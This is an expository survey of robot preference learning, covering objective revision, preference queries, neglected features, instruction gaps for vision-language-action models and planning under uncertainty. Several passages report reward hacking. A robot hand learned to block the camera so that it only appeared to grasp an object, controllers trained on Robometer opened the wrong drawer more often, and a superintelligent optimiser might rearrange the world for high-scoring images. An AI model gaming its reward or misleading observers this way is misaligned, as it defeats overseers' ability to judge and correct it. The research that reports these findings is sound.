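This is because the robot then moves resources only from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more. In a reversed version of Neth's example of a fast but careless robot, x starts at 1 and y at 4.17, which gives a utility of 5.17, and x is nine times as sensitive as y. The person tells the robot to raise x, and utility rises to 6.64 when both attributes reach 3.32. If the person is late with the next revision, the robot keeps raising x and utility starts to fall.

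With more attributes, the guarantee can end before the robot reaches the best state, because it holds only until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Under a stronger assumption, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated revision converges to the best feasible state if the objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds every other attribute constant.

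Neth replies that people use incomplete objectives because they cannot measure everything they care about. A person who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need an incomplete objective. A robot also cannot easily hold constant an attribute that nobody can measure. He suggests a more modest procedure in which people let the robot optimise the best objective available, stop it when things start to get worse, and try to write a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. It does not guarantee reaching the best state, or even improving on the starting one, since things may get worse immediately.

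People cannot always tell when a robot's objective is wrong. Damage may appear long after the robot caused it, or something else may have caused it. A robot can also learn behaviour that misleads the person watching. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot hand through one camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. People relying on that view would have had no reason to revise the objective.

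Some robot systems already include a form of revision. *EvoHIL* (2026) describes a system for manipulation tasks in which a classifier supplies the reward by judging whether the robot has succeeded. When people confirm a success, the system uses the confirmation to update the classifier, which changes later rewards. The researchers studied it on six tasks with two kinds of robot. The person here corrects the robot's measure of success at a known task, which is much easier than noticing that the task description omits the carpet. Marklund and colleagues (2026) leave open whether continual revision can prevent a very capable agent from causing catastrophe.

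### How closely physical robots match the theory

The optimisers in these theorems can reach any feasible state, predict the result of every action and keep improving their score indefinitely. A physical robot arm has only a few joints, a speed limit and a task that ends. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and is useless but harmless. But a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the highest-scoring images.

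Between these extremes, they prove that limited optimisation can do some good. However little information about the true objective the designer can supply, there is a modelled objective that uses no more than that information and gives better results than acting without any, provided that the robot stays close enough to its uninformed behaviour. They assume only that some of the best uninformed ways of behaving sometimes turn out better than others. Cross and colleagues also favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick from among the better options instead of taking the best.

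How much optimisation is too much depends on the errors in the objective. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of further optimisation depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. As these errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. A spike in the objective at the worst state is an extreme error of this kind, but a weak optimiser may never reach that state.

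Robots also plan with imperfect models of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one way of behaving scores better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. This is essentially unavoidable when the robot has a large set of behaviours to choose from. But the robot can avoid a weaker form of the problem if it plans within a certain horizon, so planning only a short way ahead may be safer.

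A weak optimiser can still do some of the damage the theory predicts. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a robot arm in simulation to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot against a written instruction. They then ran the controllers on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

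| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting controller) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with the other drawers reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer raised the robot's success rate but nearly tripled how often it opened the wrong drawer, which a designer who looked only at the success rate would have missed. Wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 percentage points between Robometer and the simulator's record, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

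Most of the starting controller's failures achieved very little and scored low. In simulation, the average score over all attempts was 0.32, compared with 0.64 for opening the right drawer and 0.61 for failures that opened the wrong one. Mild optimisation makes an outcome more frequent when it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace, so both of these outcomes became more frequent. Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that requires only the starting controller's attempts. They used it to predict correctly whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their simulation studies, making seven of the nine predictions before training.

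The last row of the table shows their fix. After each simulated attempt, they returned the drawers not named in the instruction to their original positions and had Robometer score the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. They also tried withholding the reward whenever another drawer had moved, which resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of holding unmentioned attributes constant. This failed because the robot often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one.

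With stronger optimisation, the robot behaved more as the theory predicts. In one set of simulations, Luo and colleagues trained the controller to choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, from which it generated its movements. With one training method, it increasingly chose the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and in both training runs the robot opened the right drawer less often after training than before.

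## Learning preferences from demonstrations and questions

A robot is less likely to need correcting if it learns more about what the person wants before it acts. It can have the person demonstrate the task, or show them two or more motions and ask which is better. Researchers call this kind of question a preference query.

### What the robot learns from each

A person who guides a robot arm from the cupboard to the desk controls its height, tilt and distance from the laptop the whole way, so one demonstration gives information about their preferences for all three. But an arm with seven joints is hard to steer, so its motion reflects both what the person wants and what they can manage. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) also cites earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they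 drive when demonstrating.

Answering a preference query takes little more than watching and pointing, but the answer contains much less information than a demonstration. A choice between two motions gives the robot at most one bit, enough to settle one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The clear advantage of a preference query is that the robot knows which options the person was choosing between, because it drew up the list itself. Freedman and colleagues showed how badly a robot can go wrong when it misjudges those options.

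The likelihood of an answer is the noisily rational formula applied to that list:

P(q | Q, θ) = exp(β · R(q; θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(ξ; θ))

Here Q is the set of motions offered, q is the one the person picks, θ is the person's preference weights, and the sum is over every motion ξ in Q. If the coffee robot asks someone to choose between the short and long routes, the probability of each choice is the same as when the robot only watches them choose.

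The robot can combine the two kinds of evidence in one belief. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the general rule for a robot that already has the relevant features:

P(θ | D, C, A) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(C | θ) · P(A | θ) · P(θ)

D stands for the demonstrations, C for any physical corrections and A for the answers. Each factor can have its own β. Suppose demonstrations are clumsy, with β = 0.5, and answers are more reliable, with β = 1. One demonstration of the long route raises the belief that the person minds the laptop from 0.5 to 0.66, and one answer in favour of the long route then raises it to 0.86.

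Mehta and Losey's system doesn't need a feature list. It trains a neural network to score the person's demonstrated motion higher than slightly altered copies of it, so a single demonstration supplies many comparisons without asking the person any questions. This assumes that the alterations make the motion worse. If the person would have been just as happy with the cup an inch higher, the network learns a preference they don't have.

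Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot should collect demonstrations before asking questions, because it can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. The proof assumes that a demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it. That assumption fails if a question makes the person notice something they had overlooked, since their next demonstration may then be better than their first.

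### Choosing a question by information gain

A robot could ask about any pair of motions it can perform, and most pairs are a waste of the person's time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which they write as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(q | Q) − average over θ of H(q | Q, θ)

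H is entropy, measured in bits. For a question with two options, it is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. It is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart.

The table applies this to the coffee robot, with β = 1 and a belief of 0.5 that the person minds the laptop.

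| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route or long route? | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Long route, or another long route a hand's breadth away? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Three trips by the short route, or three by the long route? | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The question about two nearly identical routes is useless. The robot can't predict the answer, but only because the person has no reason to prefer either route. Tripling the number of trips makes the difference matter more to both kinds of person, so each answers more reliably and the robot learns nearly three times as much.

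An earlier rule, called volume removal, in effect chooses questions only by how evenly the robot's predicted answers split, so it would pick the useless question from this table. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is always among the best by that rule. In their example of a nearly useless question, a car assigns equal probability to every merging speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour that the passenger might prefer. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 cuts the range in half, but hardly any passenger could answer.

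In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

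### Choosing a question by maximum regret

Under information gain, every difference between objectives is worth learning, even one that would never change what the robot does. Suppose the robot knows that a person minds the laptop but can't tell whether the penalty is 3 or 30. It could ask them to choose between the short route and a detour of length 10. They would almost certainly choose the short route if the penalty is 3 and the detour if it is 30, so their answer would provide about 0.99 bits of information. But if the robot's only alternative to the short route is the usual detour of length 2, it should take that detour whether the penalty is 3 or 30.

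Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by the cost of being wrong. If the robot plans for weights w and the person's weights are really w′, the regret is

r(w, w′) = c(P_w, w′) / c(P_w′, w′)

where P_w is the best path for weights w, and c(P, w′) is the cost of path P to a person with weights w′. The robot looks for two sets of weights that are both plausible and would each make the other's best path expensive. It maximises

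b(w) · b(w′) · [r(w, w′) + r(w′, w)]

where b is its belief, and asks the person to choose between the two best paths. In the coffee example, taking someone who minds past the laptop costs them 4 instead of 2, and taking someone who doesn't mind the long way costs them 2 instead of 1. Both regrets are 2. With penalties of 3 and 30 the best path is the same, so both regrets are 1, the lowest possible value, and the robot has no reason to ask.

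Wilde and colleagues compared the two rules on simulated users. In a driving task with four features, the rules did about equally well after ten questions. In a harder task, a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights, most of them for areas the user wanted it to use or avoid. The rules recovered the weights equally badly. But with the regret rule, the robot found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions, while with information gain its average path error was still about 0.15 after eight. The regret rule also produced easier questions in the driving task, where the simulated user gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain.

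A robot that learns only enough about a person's preferences to choose one path may choose badly when its surroundings change. This mattered little in the driving task, where robots that had found good paths in one traffic situation tended to find them in others. For the mobile robot, success between one pair of locations did not predict success between another, because the new route crossed areas the questions had never covered.

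### Unimportant or merely neglected

Demonstrations can also mislead a robot about what it needs to ask. Suppose someone guides the arm to the desk three times, keeping the cup within a degree of upright but passing the laptop at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy keeping the cup level to watch the distance.

In 2026 Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu published two papers on this ambiguity. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the earlier of them, models it by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

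P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₙθₙφₙ(ξ))

For feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how reliably they attend to it while demonstrating. Only the product θᵢβᵢ affects what they do. A person who doesn't care (θᵢ = 0) and a person who never attends (βᵢ = 0) therefore produce the same demonstrations, however many the robot collects. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses one β for all features, so it infers from the scattered distances that the person doesn't care.

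The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* starts by finding the features that vary too much in a person's demonstrations. Judging whether a spread of 20 centimetres is too much requires a standard, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who pursue different combinations of features and record how much each feature varies when a demonstrator pursues it and when they don't. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to the person's real demonstrations to find the set of features they most probably did not pursue.

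This test can't tell whether a person neglected a feature or doesn't care about it. A language model, GPT-5.2, helps by judging beforehand which features matter to the task. It was given a list that included the laptop, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and had to keep only those that people would expect to cause clear trouble if ignored. The robot never asks about the rest, so a person who wanted the cup kept away from the apple would get no chance to say so.

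### Asking for another demonstration

The robot names the feature it is still uncertain about in a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it gives the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features. In simulation, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

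In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot then asked each person for new demonstrations in three different ways. Whenever it named a feature, it named the one that the initial demonstrations had neglected. The results table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's chosen motions, as a fraction of the range from the worst available motion to the best.

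| How the robot asked | Average change |
|---|---|
| Asked for a demonstration and gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| First performed the motion it had learned | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Named the feature, but learned with one β for all demonstrations | −0.017 |

Only naming the feature helped, and the effect was small. The last row suggests that most of the effect came from the robot knowing what the person had attended to. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But a robot that gives no guidance has no reason to use that weighting, and people who watched the robot's motion often misidentified what was wrong with it.

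Participants did not find the task less taxing when the robot named a feature. Five preferred this approach, five preferred to see the robot's motion first, and two preferred no guidance. The phrase "distance to the laptop" was also ambiguous. Some people took it as a request to show a safe working distance and moved the arm closer than they otherwise would have, while others kept it as far away as they could.

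### Asking for a comparison

A person who has struggled to demonstrate something may struggle again if asked for another demonstration, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot follow up with preference queries instead. Before it asks, the robot has to correct its belief about what the person wants. Suppose someone who cares about the laptop absent-mindedly demonstrates the short route twice. The robot's belief that they care falls to 0.03, and it would take four answers in favour of the long route to raise it above 0.5. If the robot recognises that the person was neglecting the laptop and resets the belief to 0.5, one such answer raises it to 0.77.

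Merker and colleagues make this repair to a belief over all the weights at once. They approximate what the robot learned from the demonstrations with a bell-shaped distribution, then edit it feature by feature:

- For features that the person demonstrated consistently, the robot keeps what it learned.
- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and starts with no opinion.
- For features that the language model calls irrelevant, it assumes a weight near zero.

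Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the information-gain rule now automatically selects questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on that feature when they compare the motions.

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a cup near a laptop and another carrying a sharp utensil near a stove, with one or two neglected features each time. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the corrected belief scored 13.0% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Because this was the best of many results, the averages better indicate what a designer could expect.

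Twelve people then took part in a two-by-two study of the cup task, which varied whether the belief was standard or corrected and whether the explanation was included. In each condition they answered ten questions about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected a person. The corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the reward. Their separate gains were about equal, and using both together produced a gain larger than the sum of the two.

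The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. It lowered the average workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. It did not make people feel that the questions covered the task better, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference.

Merker and colleagues compared these workload ratings with those from the earlier demonstration study. Physical demand was 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for guiding, but with 12 people in each group this difference was not significant. Answering questions clearly takes less physical effort, but it is less clear that it takes less thought.

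These results come from favourable conditions. Simulated demonstrators produced the starting demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrators had neglected. When the robot had to work this out itself in the simulations, it sometimes flagged a well-demonstrated feature as neglected and threw away good information. Both papers start from a given list of features, so neither method would help someone worried about a carpet if the carpet isn't on the list.

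The explanation also has a drawback. If people look only at the laptop, their answers show that they want the cup further from it but not how much extra height or tilt they would accept in return. In simulations with one neglected feature, the corrected belief with explanations improved quickly, then got worse with further questions. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so the others had to shrink as the laptop's weight grew, and no answer gave evidence against this shift. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not tested when to do so.

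### Whether answers reveal preferences or form them

The formulas above treat a person's weights as fixed before the first question, and each answer as independent of the ones before. A person who has never thought about cups and laptops may make up their mind while answering, then keep later answers consistent with that choice. The robot would then count one hasty choice as several separate pieces of evidence, just as it overstates the evidence from a habit.

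In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features before answering questions, to encourage them to be consistent. This precaution suggests that inconsistent answers are a real problem. Ranking the features first makes the data cleaner, but it may also have settled preferences that people held only loosely.

People also learn about the robot from the questions it asks, as Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) argue in *Here's What I've Learned*. In their example, a robot has already learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question shows one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't. A person seeing this will naturally think the robot is still confused about stacking, and might choose the low motion just to correct that. Habibian and colleagues found that when questions were chosen only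 to inform the robot, people learned no more about what it had learned than they did from random questions. When questions were chosen both to inform the robot and to show what it had learned, the robot learned just as quickly and people could follow its progress.

An explanation that tells people what to focus on may influence their preferences more than questions alone. Merker and colleagues gave participants their objectives, then measured how well the robot recovered them, so drawing attention to the laptop could only remind participants of something they were supposed to want. A person with no settled view might come to care about the laptop because the robot keeps mentioning it. Researchers could test this by asking different people the same questions in different orders, with and without the explanation, and checking weeks later whether they still agreed with their answers. If they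 did, a robot could reasonably serve the preference even though its questions had helped create it. If their answers depended on the order and they soon stopped agreeing with them, the robot would mostly have learned how its questions affected their answers.

### Why the robot needs to see bad behaviour

Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated motions because a real arm can't safely perform arbitrary ones. A safety filter would have made a real arm usable, but only by removing every unacceptable motion from the questions. For example, if neither motion in a question goes near a laptop, the answer can't show how bad it would be to pass close to one.

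Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models that score video of robots have this gap in general. Public robot data consists mostly of successes, because failures are expensive or dangerous to produce and researchers who train robots by imitation filter them out. Tian and colleagues checked how often three recent reward models ranked pairs of real robot runs in the same order as human evaluators' scores did. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects but only 0.52 to 0.62 for using tools, where guessing would give 0.5. In one of their own tests, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. It knocked the bowl, but the models' scores kept rising because the lid was getting closer to the table.

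They then gave one of the models, which uses GPT-5, examples of failure before it scored new runs. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding images from failed runs raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10% only when the examples also included moment-by-moment scores showing where the run went wrong. The failures came from the same tasks the model later judged, so the gains may be smaller on a task whose typical failures nobody has recorded.

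One objection is that the models lack touch and sound, which failure data cannot supply. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these runs accurately without sensing the forces involved. A second objection is that a model could report its own uncertainty instead. They reply that a model trained only on successes cannot learn from them how often it wrongly approves a failure.

But having failures in the training data may not be enough. The paper *Robometer* describes failed and mediocre runs as abundant in large robot datasets, and trains its reward model partly on comparisons between runs. When Luo and colleagues used that model in their drawer experiments, it still scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one. A robot may need training examples of the particular failures that look like success, and people have to recognise those failures before they can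 label them.

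## What people leave out of instructions

Most people would rather tell a robot what they want than guide its arm or compare its motions. Many recent robots allow this by using a vision-language-action model. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) defines this as a neural network that takes the current camera image, the instruction and sometimes the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs the next short stretch of motion. Engineers train the network on demonstrations, adjusting it to make the demonstrators' motions as probable as possible given the images and instructions.

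A robot trained this way is given an instruction instead of an explicit reward function, and its network imitates what demonstrators did after similar instructions. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), each training demonstration typically comes with a high-level instruction that states the goal of the task. If someone asks for coffee without mentioning the laptop, how far the robot stays from the laptop depends on the habits of the people it learned from. *Gaze2Act* (2026) points out that most of these systems assume words can fully describe a person's intent.

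### How instructions change as tasks grow

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied how much people put into words. Fifty college students with no robotics experience watched videos of a simulated arm completing 15 tasks, which ranged from putting a banana in a bowl to clearing away toys. For each task, they wrote what they would say to another person to get the same result, which gave 750 instructions. Xu and Wu had the students address a person because instructions to a robot might have been unnaturally literal.

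They divided each task into moves, and each move into an action, an object and a destination. They then scored each instruction on three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of these components that the instruction mentions at all.
- **Groundedness** is the share that it names directly, so the listener doesn't have to work out from the scene what it means.
- **Decomposition** is the number of moves that it spells out separately, divided by the number the task requires.

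Suppose a banana and an apple have to go into a bowl, and someone says "Put all the fruit in the bowl". The task has two moves, each with an action, an object and a destination, so there are six components. "Put" names both actions and "the bowl" names both destinations. "All the fruit" mentions both objects, but the listener has to look at the table to see what they are. Coverage is therefore 6/6, or 1, and groundedness is 4/6, or 0.67. Decomposition is 1/2 because one phrase covers both moves.

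| Moves in the task | Average words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

People gave slightly longer instructions for longer tasks but spelled out much less. A decomposition of 0.21 means roughly one phrase for every five moves. People shortened their instructions mainly when the task made that easy. When the moves had no simple rule in common, 63% of instructions listed each one, compared with 12% when a rule such as "all the black objects" covered them. When the task had an obvious purpose, such as clearing up toys, 55% of instructions stated that purpose or something similarly general.

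The participants were describing a task they had just watched, so they had no reason to care about the arm's height or route. The three measures also don't cover such preferences. An instruction to put the cup on the desk can score 1 on all three without mentioning the laptop. The scores therefore probably understate how much people leave out when they want something done in a particular way.

### Which omissions robots recover from

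Xu and Wu then tested three trained robot controllers on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts for each task and instruction. A language model wrote the instructions so that the researchers could control what each one left out. When twenty other people saw these instructions next to human-written ones, they correctly picked the human-written one 53% of the time, close to chance. The table gives the results for π0.5, the most successful controller, on instructions that listed every move separately.

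| What the robot had to work out | Success | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.0% | – |
| Which object or place a description meant | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| The action, from the desired result | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| The objects and destinations | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| The goal, from the person's intent | 22.8% | 15.2 |

The robot did fairly well when the camera image or the rest of the sentence could supply the missing information. "The banana should be in the bowl" leaves little doubt about the action, whereas "I need room on this table" leaves out what to move and where to put it.

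The robots also failed more often when the instruction didn't list each move. On the tasks with several moves, π0.5 succeeded 23.5% of the time when the instruction listed each move, and 13.1% when one phrase covered them all. Across the three controllers, each unlisted move lowered the success rate by 4.4 to 5.2 percentage points, about as much as a missing action, object or destination. The robots depend on these details most in long tasks, which is also where people leave them out most often.

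Part of the 15-point loss may come from how the benchmark defines success. It checks for a particular end state, so a robot that makes room by moving the banana to a shelf fails if the task was to put it in the bowl, although many people would be satisfied. *RoboLab* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, argues that a robot that understands a task should do about as well with a vague instruction as with a specific one. That test is fair only if the vague instruction still makes clear which result is required. Otherwise the robot has to guess which of several acceptable results the designers chose.

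### Failing to understand and failing to execute

Even when the instruction left nothing out, π0.5 failed in 62% of attempts, so missing information doesn't explain most of its failures. Xu and Wu kept the complete instructions and changed only how they delivered them. When they gave another controller, π0-FAST, one move at a time instead of the whole list, its success rate on tasks with several moves rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between moves added a further 11.8 percentage points for π0.5, probably because the arm began each move from a more familiar position. The simulator signalled when each move was complete, which a person would have to do at home.

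A robot can also complete a task while ignoring a preference that the person did state. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added preferences to simulated household tasks, such as keeping away from the stove or picking up a mug by its handle. It graded how well each successful run met the preference as 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and gave failed runs 0. Without training on preferences, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks with preferences about motion and all of those with preferences about handling. But its average preference scores were 24.4% and 25%, the same as if every successful run had earned ¼.

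Further training on demonstrations of the preferences raised the average score to 82%. The score fell to 28% when the same tasks and preferences appeared in rooms with a new layout. The robot completed only 37% of these tasks, but its successful runs still earned about three quarters of the available marks, so it lost more marks by failing the task than by neglecting the preference.

### Finding goals the person did not state

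Before it moves, a robot could try to work out what an instruction leaves out. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can do this on 500 puzzles from five standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks. In each puzzle, the simulated person has up to six goals but gives the robot only some of them. The person also has false beliefs about the starting situation, so the plan they expect would not work. The language model is given this plan, the person's beliefs and the true situation, and has to name every goal. The researchers varied the goals at random, so common sense about what people usually want is little help.

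None of the models asked a question without being told to, although the prompt did ask them for an answer. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the problem, but named the complete set in only 12% to 52% of puzzles. The researchers then told the models to ask questions, and another language model that knew the goals answered as the person. Gemma-4-26B's complete answers rose from 13% to 42% on the block puzzles, but Qwen's fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers.

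Getting answers to questions also made the models more likely to add goals the person didn't have. Qwen did this in 11% of its responses without questions and 36% with them. The simulated person sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes said false things, so these results are weak evidence about questions to real people. The models were also fairly small, and stronger ones may do better.

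*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) modifies the assistance game by replacing the fixed θ with a set of possible goals, written in ordinary language, that changes during a conversation. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it must contain no dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, it ranks the remaining goals by comparing them in pairs.

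Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise method always found it. When the language model wrote ten candidates itself, the method was right only 33% of the time. This suggests that the model can pick the right goal from a list but often fails to generate it. A robot that lacks a feature has a similar problem.

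### Combining words with actions

A robot that works beside someone can also learn from what they do. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) suggests using the person's words to identify a broad goal, then their actions to infer how they want it done.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a system of this kind for cooking. A simulated cook gives two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and starts making one of 30 recipes. The robot doesn't know the list of recipes. It uses a language model to suggest dishes that fit both the words and the cook's actions so far, then plans a few steps ahead and takes an action that suits the likely dishes. It asks a question if

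H(g) > C · log n

where H(g) is the entropy of its belief over n possible dishes and C is the cost of interrupting. This cost is high just after a question and then falls. Since log n is the highest value H(g) can take, C sets the fraction of the maximum uncertainty at which the robot asks. Two equally likely dishes give a fraction of 1, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. If C is 0.6, the robot asks only in the first case.

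Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated trials with each system. The last row of the table is for the smaller of the two language models they tried.

| What the robot used | How often its first guess was right | Average mistakes per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only (Ma and colleagues' method) | 57% | 13.4 |
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Words and actions | 58% | 4.9 |
| Words, actions and questions | 75% | 4.1 |

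Combining words with actions cut mistakes by more than half but barely improved the robot's first guess. Part of that reduction may come from better planning, since the new system also plans ahead and the dialogue method does not. Asking questions did improve the guesses, and the robot asked only about two per meal. With the larger language model, the first guess was right 79% of the time and mistakes fell to 3.1.

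The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with members of their research group, in which the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step. One participant asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and correctly inferred from the answer that they were making a salad.

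*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue drone that handles unclear wording separately from uncertainty about its movement. If someone tells the drone to fetch medicine from "the box" and there are several boxes, it asks which one. It asks about a possible obstacle only if the answer could change its route. In tests in a real room with three different commands, it always succeeded and asked an average of 1.3 questions. A version that asked about everything also always succeeded but asked an average of 2.7, and a version that never asked succeeded a third of the time.

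In its other mode, the drone uses its human partner's position and direction of travel to predict which task they will do next. This cut the time the pair needed by 25% compared with a drone that ignored its partner's intentions. The type of task determines which mode the drone uses, so the drone can't yet use a person's movements to clarify an ambiguous instruction.

### What common sense supplies

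Language models contain a lot of information about what people usually want. In an example from *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a person says "I'm thirsty" and the robot has to infer that a cup or a drink is relevant. A robot could use the same kind of information to infer that most people don't want coffee near a laptop. But it can't infer from this whether a particular person minds, and the information may be wrong even about people in general. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) warns that a language model's common sense may not match how real households behave.

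*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn from three demonstrations what a person prefers, such as where to store food or in what order to do chores. The model was then given an instruction such as "Prepare an apple" in a new scene, with no mention of the preference. Its error was the number of edits needed to turn its plan into the correct one. The table shows the average error for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which learned from video.

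| How the model planned | Storage and handling | Order of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the demonstrations | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| After writing down the preference it inferred | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| After the researchers told it the preference | 0.2 | 10.2 |

For storage and handling, the model planned almost perfectly when given the preference, so nearly all its error came from failing to infer it. Having the model write the preference down first halved the error. For the order of tasks, the model still made many errors when given the preference, so planning was a large part of the difficulty.

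A robot can use common sense as a starting belief and then correct it by observing the person. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.95 that a person minds the laptop, but this person doesn't mind and takes the short route. With β = 1, one such trip lowers the robot's belief to 0.76, and a second lowers it to 0.34. A robot that relied on common sense alone would keep taking the long route. But if a person's preference is so unusual that the language model never suggests it, the robot has no probability to update.

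## Planning while the objective is still uncertain

A robot bringing someone coffee has to choose a route even if it is unsure whether they mind it passing the laptop. If it believes with probability p that they mind, the short route has an expected reward of −4p − (1 − p), or −1 − 3p, and the long route has −2. The long route is therefore better whenever p exceeds one third. The threshold is below one half because taking the short route when the person minds loses twice as much reward as taking the long route when they don't.

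### When a question is worth asking

The robot could also ask first. A perfectly reliable answer would let it take the right route for either kind of person. The resulting gain in expected reward is the most that asking can add on one delivery.

| Belief that the person minds | Best expected reward without asking | Expected reward with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.30 (short route) | −1.10 | 0.20 |
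| 0.33 | −2.00 (either route) | −1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | −2.00 (long route) | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.77 | −2.00 (long route) | −1.77 | 0.23 |

The answer is most valuable at a probability of one third, where the routes look equally good. Entropy is highest at one half, so a robot that asks whenever entropy is high will not always ask when the answer matters most.

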